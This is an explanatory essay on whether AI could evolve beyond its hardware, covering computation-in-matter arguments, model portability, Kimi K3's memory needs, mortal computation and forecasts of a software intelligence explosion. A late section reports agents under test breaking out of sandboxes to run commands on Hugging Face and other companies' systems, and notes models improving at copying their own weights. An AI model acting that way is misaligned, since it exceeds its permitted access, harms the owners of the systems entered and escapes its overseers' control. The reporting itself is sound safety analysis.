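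Chalmers's solution is to look at the parts of a computation. A computer's memory has many cells, and the next value of each cell depends on the values of particular others. To implement the computation, a system must have separate regions that correspond to these cells and affect one another in the same ways. A system could still match the computation falsely, but only if every region kept a record of the previous states of all the regions. With three regions, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers admits that a complete theory should also exclude these impossibly large systems, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since real computers sometimes move data around.

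Neural networks raise a newer version of the problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have matching effects. But they report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about networks that can already do a task. If the matching between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated, and the network is large enough and meets a few other conditions, it implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem doesn't apply to Searle's wall, which can't do the task. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that many of these matchings explain little, and that a good one should also let us predict how the network will handle new inputs.

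The philosopher Mark Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, he imagines removing from a supposedly conscious robot the parts of its program that a particular run never uses. The robot still does the same things, so he finds it hard to see how its experience could change. But what remains is only a fixed sequence of states, and *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) argues that a rock can produce such a sequence too. So if running the program made the robot conscious, the rock would also be conscious. Bishop takes this to show that computation alone is not enough for consciousness.

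Bishop's argument is somewhat persuasive against computational theories of experience, but much less so against a requirement that a system be able to do certain things. A chatbot is useful because a different question would have produced a different answer. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) proposes testing whether anyone can make an object behave in one way or another. Someone might build a computer from a rock's particles, but the rock as it stands doesn't respond to instructions.

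Using the rock would also be impractical. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that Putnam can choose his labels only after someone has worked out the computation. To read a chatbot's next answer from the rock, someone would first have to find the answer another way, presumably by running the chatbot on a real computer.

In a more modest sense, all objects process information. Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that they register information "merely by existing", and interactions between particles can count as simple operations. But each object carries out only the computation that corresponds to its own physical behaviour, not every program.

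If Putnam and Searle were right, though, the rock would have been running NIM long before Ferranti created it, and it would also be running every AI that nobody has yet written. An AI could not gain this freedom by improving, because even the simplest program would always have had it. The computation would also still depend on a physical object, the rock.

### Programs in the dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) extends the idea beyond a single rock. The character Paul Durham makes a software simulation of himself, called a Copy, and computes moments of its life out of order. The Copy experiences them in the right order and notices nothing. Durham concludes that the moments of a mind can be scattered anywhere in space and time. If so, random events throughout the universe, which the novel calls dust, already contain every possible mind.

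Durham's experiment wouldn't work as described. A web page called *Dust* objects that nobody can calculate the Copy's final state, including its memories, without first calculating the states that produce those memories. In *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that this is almost certainly true. He suggests that Durham could have calculated the missing states in some obscure code first. He also concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state would be the same however the computer arrived at it.

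Chalmers's reply to Putnam is less effective against the dust theory, which rejects Chalmers's idea of causation. If causation is only a pattern of matching states, as the theory holds, then scattered events that fit the pattern are as good as a working computer. Egan says he has never heard a convincing refutation of the theory on purely logical grounds.

But he doesn't take the theory very seriously, because the universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained lasting observers were real, far more observers would live among chaotic events than in a world with simple, uniform laws. This argument assumes that we can work out what an observer should expect to see by counting arrangements. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* suggests that lawful worlds may contain a higher density of observers, which would weaken the argument.

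Another objection in the same discussion matters more for AI, which is that nobody can interact with a mind whose states are scattered throughout space and time. Samantha talks to Theodore through his phone, so something has to receive his words and send back a reply that depends on them. Like the rock, the dust would also contain every program at all times, so if Samantha exists in the dust after her upgrade, she was there before it too.

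### If the universe is mathematics

The physicist Max Tegmark gives a different reason to think that a mind might not need matter. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2008), he assumes that a reality exists independently of human beings. A complete description of it should make sense to an alien or a computer with no human concepts, so it would have to leave out words such as "particle" and contain only abstract elements and the relations between them. Such a system is a mathematical structure, and Tegmark concludes that the universe is one. He also proposes that every mathematical structure exists in the same way as ours, which would mean that a simulated world exists even if nobody runs the simulation.

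Some physicists have made similar claims about computation. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. The cells are usually assumed to be made of something, but a more radical view holds that nothing underlies the computation and that hardware itself consists of software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is little positive evidence for such theories. Abstract objects also don't seem to cause anything, so it is hard to see how they could produce a world of causes and effects. Tegmark's critics can also accept that mathematics describes the universe completely without accepting that the universe is mathematics, because even a complete description of a thing is not the thing itself.

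Even if Tegmark is right about what hardware ultimately is, his theory doesn't give a program in our universe a way to run without it. A chatbot would still depend on its data centre, because the chatbot, the chips and the electricity would all be parts of one mathematical structure. If that structure includes a power failure, it also includes the chatbot stopping. There may be another structure in which the same chatbot continues without chips, but that would be a separate universe, and the chatbot there couldn't answer anyone in this one. Mathematical structures also don't change over time, so all of them would exist whether or not any AI improved.

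### Physics that nobody has discovered yet

Known physics is incomplete, so an AI might be able to use laws that nobody has yet discovered, and a very capable AI might discover them itself. It would be rash to rule this out, since physicists have been wrong about the limits of computation before, as when von Neumann's limit turned out to be too strict. Some limits may also be too generous. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects lower Lloyd's maximum speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

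Some physical theories, taken on their own, allow unlimited computation. Classical mechanics, for example, sets no minimum time for a step. A Zeno machine takes one second over its first step and half as long over each step that follows, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. But under the Margolus–Levitin limit, halving the length of a step doubles the minimum energy the machine needs. No finite amount of energy would be enough for infinitely many steps, and the machine would probably collapse into a black hole well before completing them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects that modern physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. He adds that even a rapidly improving AI would need factories to make its computers.

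New physics could change the minimum energy for a computational step or the maximum memory in a given volume. It could also reveal a new medium for computing, perhaps dark matter or the structure of space itself, as in Clarke's novel. In both cases, the AI would have different and possibly much better hardware.

A computation with no physical basis would be a much stranger discovery. Suppose someone destroyed every computer and an AI kept answering questions. Physicists would look for whatever stored its memories and produced its replies. If they found something that had distinct states, changed in a regular way and could move a loudspeaker, they would probably call it physical, as they did with radio waves, even if it broke laws they now accept.

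A sceptic could object that this makes the need for hardware true by definition, because "physical" then covers anything that scientists might find. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, the word is probably too narrow, and if it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what it covers. But the argument doesn't need the word. Anything that computes has to change state over time, and its earlier states have to affect its later ones. To answer Theodore, it also has to affect his phone. If an immaterial soul could do all this, it would serve the AI as hardware does now, although the limits of Landauer, Bekenstein and the others might not apply to it. Something that never changes and affects nothing can't run a program, whatever scientists discover about energy or space.

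## Can an AI leave the machine it runs on?

A running AI needs physical hardware, but it doesn't always need the same hardware. Developers routinely move AI models between computers, and a company can train a model in one data centre and run it in several others. If moving to another computer counted as evolving beyond its hardware, AI would have done so decades ago, as would other software.

Even so, a large model copied to another machine also needs suitable chips there, software that works on those chips and, if it was in the middle of a task, a record of what it was doing.

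### How to move a model

A move starts with one computer reading the AI's weights, which are numbers, from its storage and sending them over a network. On the way, the weights are pulses of light in a fibre or electrical signals in a wire. The receiving computer checks that they have arrived without errors. The original file stays where it was, so a move is a copy followed by a deletion.

The new computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory, because it reads them again for every piece of text. Large models usually run on accelerators, chips that have their own memory and do huge numbers of multiplications at once. If a model is too big for one accelerator, the software splits the weights across several, which exchange partial results many times for every piece of text.

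The accelerators also need instructions they can run. The model's code contains steps such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", but the fastest way to do this differs from chip to chip. Engineers write short programs called kernels for the most common operations on each type of chip, and a compiler generates the rest. Chips without a special kernel can often use a general version, but it is usually slower.

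If an AI moves during a conversation, the new computer also needs the conversation so far. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation for every new word. The old computer can send these results, or it can send only the text and let the new one recompute them. An AI that works on longer tasks may also need its files, saved notes and passwords.

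### A model with 2.8 trillion weights

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. According to the model's description page, *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text. Most of the weights belong to "experts", sections of the network that specialise during training. Each layer with experts has 896 of them, and the model picks 16 for each piece of text. The amount of calculation therefore depends on the 104 billion weights in use, but the memory has to hold all 2.8 trillion because the next piece of text may need different experts.

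Moonshot stores the experts' weights in only four bits each, or half a byte. Every group of 32 weights also shares an eight-bit scale factor, which brings the average to about 0.53 bytes. The other weights take two bytes each. AMD (2026), which makes one of the accelerators that can run the model, published a breakdown of the memory it needs:

| What the memory holds | Size |
|---|---|
| Experts: about 2.723 trillion weights at 0.53 bytes | 1,446.5 GB |
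| Everything else: about 57 billion weights at 2 bytes | 114.4 GB |
| All the weights | 1,560.9 GB |
| Share of the weights on each of eight accelerators | 205.1 GB |
| Extra memory on each accelerator for a text of a million pieces | 15.5 GB |
| Memory available on each accelerator | 309.2 GB |

Each accelerator holds slightly more than an eighth of the total because all eight keep their own copy of some weights. Five of these accelerators would not have enough memory even for the weights alone. With eight, the weights and the long text take up about 71% of the memory, leaving the rest for temporary results.

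The number of chips needed depends on the type of chip. vLLM is a free program for running language models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of 16 Nvidia B200s for Kimi K3, because eight don't have enough memory. At about 1,000 watts each, they use about 16 kilowatts at full power, not counting cooling.

Copying the weights to another machine can be easier than getting the software to work there. At ten gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centres, copying 1,561 gigabytes takes about 21 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 35 hours. When Kimi K3 came out, it depended on so many unfinished versions of other programs that vLLM's developers told users to download one large package containing all of them. The installation guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, also specifies a recent version of Nvidia's driver, the program that lets the operating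 system control the chip. Anyone with an older driver has to update it or rebuild part of the software.

Moving a conversation to new accelerators also means sending either the results the model has stored or the text itself. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 24 store results that grow with the length of the text, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary that they overwrite as they go. vLLM can use one group of accelerators to read a user's text and another to write the reply, so it regularly sends both kinds of stored results between them. It also sends an index of where everything belongs and clears unused space at the receiving end so that an earlier user's data can't leak in. For a text of a million tokens, the stored results take up about 15 gigabytes and the text only a few megabytes. Sending the text is therefore much quicker, but the new accelerators then have to process all of it again.

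Kimi K3 can run with much less fast memory if its experts stay on a solid-state drive and the computer loads only the ones that each piece of text needs. Each piece needs 16 of every 896 experts, or about 26 gigabytes, so a drive that reads ten gigabytes per second would take more than two seconds per piece. vLLM, in its basic configuration, produced 118 pieces per second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The slower computer would run the same model, but it would take about five hours to write a long answer that takes the GB300s a minute.

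### Mortal and immortal computation

Kimi K3's weights work on different chips because digital hardware tolerates small differences between devices. No two transistors are exactly alike, but a digital chip treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small variations don't change the result. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, called this kind of computation "immortal" in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his reason: "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies."

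In what Hinton called "mortal" computation, the weights work only on the device that learned them. For example, a chip could store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component (how easily electricity flows through it). When the chip applies a voltage, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the two numbers without digital circuits. Joining the wires adds the currents. This could use far less energy than digital arithmetic, but the components would all be slightly different. If the chip itself were used for training, the weights would adapt to these differences, and the chip could work well despite its imperfect parts. The same weights on another chip would give worse answers or nonsense.

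Hinton suggested that the knowledge could still outlast the chip if a second device learned to imitate the first one's answers, as a student learns from a teacher. This takes many examples and gives only an approximate copy. It also has to happen while the first device still works, because nobody could restore the system from a backup of its weights.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* makes the contrast more precise. Every digital processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of basic operations, and engineers design whole families of chips to carry out the same list. A computation is immortal if it consists entirely of such operations, because any chip that can carry out those operations can run it. All other computations are mortal. An immortal computation still needs a suitable device, though not a particular one, so it would not survive the destruction of every such device.

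Hinton's distinction between mortal and immortal computation is about whether a second machine could do the same thing after receiving the same numbers, and today's digital computers clearly can. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that immortal computations have never existed, because software is only the way hardware is configured, but the distinction is useful even if all computation is physical.

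More advanced AI may also be less portable than today's. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general abilities may need computation that is inseparable from its physical material, as in living things, and that this could also save energy. The energy argument is fairly strong, since a brain runs on about 20 watts, but the one about ability is weaker because AI systems have become much more capable since 2023 while still using ordinary digital chips.

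### The circuit that evolved to fit its chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly in hardware. He used a reconfigurable chip made of small cells. A string of bits loaded into the chip sets which logic gate each cell acts as and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with 18 bits per cell, so a string of 1,800 bits specified each possible circuit.

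The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock, a regular electrical pulse, to measure how long each wave lasts, but Thompson didn't provide one. This made the task difficult because a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one wave of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

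Thompson's program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played both tones several times and measured how different the outputs were. It then made the next generation by combining strings and changing a few bits at random, with the best circuits having the most descendants. After several thousand generations and two or three weeks, one circuit could tell the tones apart perfectly.

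The circuit was hard to explain. Thompson could fix the outputs of many of its hundred cells at a constant value without any effect. But the circuit worked less well when he fixed certain other cells, even though they had no connection that could carry a signal to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), a short article in an electronics magazine, also describes parts that looked unnecessary but turned out to be essential.

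Thompson then loaded the same string into a different part of the chip, where the cells were supposed to be identical, and the circuit's score dropped by about 7%. The circuit also worked perfectly only within the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during the experiment. This dependence on the hardware was only partial. Another member of the final population worked perfectly in the new location, and about a hundred more generations restored the lost performance there.

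Selection had favored anything that helped on that piece of silicon, including its accidental features, and had given no advantage to circuits that would work elsewhere. Evolution can therefore make a system more dependent on its hardware, but it doesn't have to. When Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tested each candidate on several chips in different conditions, evolution produced a circuit that could cope with the differences. The earlier result also comes from a very small circuit, and it doesn't show that large AI models become tied to their chips as they improve. Developers train these models in digital arithmetic so that the weights will work on many machines.

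### The same weights, different answers

Even digital chips don't always give the same result for the same calculation, because they round numbers. A machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits than this, but they split long sums in different ways, so the last digits of the result can differ.

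The effect is usually tiny, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ too. In 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on different types and numbers of accelerators, with different numbers of questions handled at once. Although the model always picked the most likely next word, with no deliberate randomness, its accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). More precise arithmetic made the differences much smaller, but it needs more memory and time.

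Bugs in the software for one type of chip can have larger effects. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. The other two affected only servers with TPUs, Google's AI accelerators. One of these two was a wrong setting that sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

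The third fault involved the compiler for the TPUs. Before Claude picks its next word, the software makes a short list of the most likely ones. Some of the TPUs' calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which word was most likely. Anthropic had a workaround, but removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for making the list, which sometimes left out the most likely word. The bug was hard to find because it came and went depending on which other operations ran before or after it. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the fix to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another.

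Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia chips, Amazon chips and Google's TPUs, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports developers' comments on how hard it is to support three platforms. But the same model normally works so well on all three that most users can't tell which one they are using. The bugs show that portability takes continuous work, though Anthropic could fix them without retraining the model.

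### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which AI systems people build. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for large networks. Graphics chips, developed for video games, handled the necessary multiplications well. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did comparable work with a handful of graphics chips.

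If Hooker is right, today's models may be good partly because they fit today's chips, and a different approach might look worse than it is because nobody has built the right hardware for it. Her theory is hard to test, since nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done. But *The Grand Illusion* (2023), a later study she wrote with Fraser Mince and others, measured one part of the problem by trying to run common functions from popular machine-learning programs on other types of chip. In some cases, more than 40% of the functions failed, and some of those that worked became far too slow to be useful.

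Kimi K3 provides more recent, mixed evidence. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's unusual design broke most of the assumptions in the team's software for running models. Yet both LMSYS and vLLM supported it on the day Moonshot released the weights, after working on it in advance with the companies involved. A lot of money and many skilled engineers can evidently overcome much of the lottery. An unusual model from a little-known researcher would probably have to wait longer for support.

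Another obstacle is that chips support different number formats. AMD's newer accelerators have circuits for Kimi K3's four-bit numbers, but the previous generation does not. The software company Shakudo reports that the fast kernels stop with an error on the older chips. Engineers can get around such problems by converting the numbers into a format the chip supports. Hyperstack, which rents out AI hardware, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100s, an older chip that wasn't on vLLM's recommended list. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started, and the setup cost 64 dollars per hour.

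AI systems may make such conversions easier, because they can already write kernels. According to Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model reduced the time for one of its own operations from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds in a test of kernel writing. A model that could quickly write good kernels for any chip would have a wider choice of hardware. But the fastest kernels usually exploit the features of one type of chip, so each new type would need new kernels.

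### Acting on a computer without running on it

An AI can affect distant computers without moving to them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model together with software that carries out its commands. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on other OpenAI servers, on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, and in a workspace that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up.

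The agents got past the controls on what they could reach, but this doesn't mean that the models moved, although many news stories about such incidents say that an AI "escaped". The agents could send instructions to a computer elsewhere and receive the results, as a person can operate a server on another continent without travelling there. The commands ran on Hugging Face's computers, while the calculations that chose them were part of OpenAI's internal tests and almost certainly ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. A model of that kind probably needs a group of accelerators, as Kimi K3 does, and servers that process datasets don't usually have them.

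Many agents can share one copy of a model's weights, which processes their requests one at a time or several at once, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. OpenAI says these agents used two models. After the incident, OpenAI moved the main model's weights to restricted storage and, on 25 July, stopped all use of that model.

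A model might leave the machine it runs on by copying its own weights to another computer. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that models were getting better at parts of this task in controlled tests. The copy would still need as much suitable hardware as any other copy of the model.

### What copying leaves behind

A digital model doesn't depend on any one device, because engineers can copy it to another. With more work, they can also adapt it to other types of chip, although it may then run slower or have new bugs. A mortal system of the kind Hinton describes could not be moved in either way.

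A copied model still needs hardware fast enough to run it, and that hardware needs power and repairs. Copying also doesn't make the model more capable, so a developer who wants a better one still has to improve the software, use more hardware or do both.

Copying can increase the total hardware an AI uses. A stored file needs very little, but each copy that runs separately needs its own memory and power. A thousand separate copies of Kimi K3 on B200s would need 16,000 chips and, at full power, about 16 megawatts before cooling.

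## How far can software improve while its hardware stays the same?

Much of AI's progress so far has come from better software, which AI systems now help to write. If AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, it would depend less on hardware, and some researchers think this could happen within a few years.

### How to measure better software

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers compare two training methods by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the old method takes 10²⁰ operations and the new one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the new method is four times as efficient.

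In several older fields, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites this estimate from Katja Grace's review of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. Grace thought the estimate was probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

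Estimates for language models are much higher. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and estimated that training efficiency had doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, making training about 22,000 times more efficient overall. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, later argued that the true figure might be ten times lower. Newer models also used more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement came from better software.

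Models from different years are also difficult to compare, because the newest get nearly full marks on old tests and the old ones fail the new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale by using the models that had taken more than one test. In the same way, a teacher could compare two students who never sat the same exam if enough other students had sat both. The paper's estimates of algorithmic efficiency are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

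A later paper takes a doubling time of 4.5 months from this work, which is about a sixfold improvement per year. Doubling every eight months would be less than a threefold improvement per year. Over five years, training would become about 180 times more efficient at the slower rate and about 10,000 times more efficient at the faster one, so the uncertainty greatly affects forecasts.

### Halving the compute never brings it to zero

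However many times researchers halve the compute needed to train an AI, it will still need some. A model with 100 billion weights that needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would take a single B200 chip about 85 years at its rated speed. If researchers halved the compute ten times, the same chip would need about a month. After 20 halvings it would need 42 minutes, and after 30 about two and a half seconds. After n halvings, the training takes 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2ⁿ operations, which is more than zero for every n.

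If the number of operations needed to train this model halved 46 times, it would be smaller than the number of weights, so training couldn't set each weight even once. At one halving every 4.5 months, that would happen in about 17 years. For a model of this size, the trend has to slow down before then, and real improvements would stop well before that point.

### Gains that appear only on large computers

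Some of the measured progress in software may depend on the simultaneous growth in hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference.

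Together, the tested inventions made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 21.7. Presumably, some of them solved the same problems. With published estimates for other improvements, including better data and mixture-of-experts models, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs at different scales. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at all earlier pieces. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute used for a typical notable model of 2023 gives an early Transformer an advantage of about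 350 times.

Another gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the network larger. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that developers should increase the number of weights and the amount of text in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this change produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold and attribute 88% of it, measured in doublings, to the new design and the new rule together.

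This helps explain the large historical estimates, but the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and a small error in the trend would become a large one when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is still 6.5 times lower than the estimate of 22,000.

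If the result is roughly right, the measured speed of software progress depends on which design you use as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same type of Transformer with experts every year and increases only the compute. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% per year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Its advantage over a Transformer without experts stays at a factor of two. The first comparison looks like rapid software progress, even though the developer has invented nothing new.

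*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes what this could mean for AI on fixed hardware. Economists often assume that an AI's capability C is the quality of its algorithms A multiplied by its training compute T:

C = A × T.

In that case, doubling A is as good as doubling the number of chips. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the AI's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the developer gets more compute. The truth is probably between these two cases. If a company with today's largest data centres stopped buying chips, it would keep the benefits of past inventions but might make new gains more slowly.

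### A feedback loop in software

So far, human researchers have done most of the work of improving AI software. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would rapidly accelerate AI progress by improving their successors. In a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration would come from better software while the stock of hardware stayed roughly constant. This could happen faster than an explosion that also relied on improving hardware, because a company can start using a new program immediately but needs years to build a chip factory.

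Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software. For example, if A doubles, the same chips might run twice as many copies of an equally good AI.
- t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A increases.
- E is the effective amount of research labour, which depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are.
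- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. Doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they often repeat one another's work, λ is lower.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one of the same percentage harder.

To find out whether progress speeds up, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

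growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software then gives the company more or better AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. We can write this as E = kA, where k is a constant, and substitute it into the equation:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, every doubling happens faster than the one before. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio called the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Fully automated software research speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for speeding up and "fizzle" for slowing down.

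The assumption that E is proportional to A works best when better software lets each AI researcher run on less compute. A company that halves the compute each one needs can run twice as many. It is less clear what happens when better software makes the AI more intelligent. One brilliant researcher may achieve things that a thousand mediocre ones can't, so counting researchers could underestimate the effect. It could also overestimate the effect, because a very large number of weak models may be of almost no use.

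If AI could do research at an expert level, there would be no shortage of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens per day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do up to eight hours of work. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than present models.

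### Is r above 1?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of three fields. If software quality has grown at a constant rate, rising labour must have exactly offset rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research input. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every two years and software quality doubled every year, r would be 2.

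Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the amount of research. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

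The number of papers is a poor measure of research. For instance, a count of papers about language leaves out the ideas from computer vision that language models have benefited from. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. And the estimates come from years in which compute grew quickly. If some of the apparent software progress needed that compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

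For a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They estimated yearly growth rates of 1.3 for its compute and 0.85 for its staff, measured on a logarithmic scale, and gave compute about two thirds of the weight in research. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1. If staff have the remaining third of the weight, this gives

r ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

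This is close enough to 1 that small errors in the data could put it on either side.

Fixed compute is a bigger problem for a software intelligence explosion. If two thirds of the research input is compute and the stock of compute doesn't grow, extra AI researchers increase only the other third. In a common economic formula, doubling the researchers then raises the total input by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. Acceleration then requires r ÷ 3 > 1, so r has to be above 3. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 3, and only the interval for language models extends above it.

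### Adding up the doublings

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve without a compute bottleneck. Averaged across the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the recent trend, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

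| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 15.1 months | 64 times |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.2 months | 512 times |
| 20th | 18 hours | 18.7 months | About 1 million times |
| 50th | 17 seconds | Just under 18.75 months | About 10¹⁵ times |

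The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. Their calculation stops there, but the equation has no stopping point. As the number of doublings increases, 0.76ⁿ approaches zero, and the total time approaches

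4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months.

Software quality would double infinitely many times in less than 19 months and become infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The equation holds hardware fixed, and this result may be the closest that mainstream research comes to predicting an AI that has outgrown its hardware.

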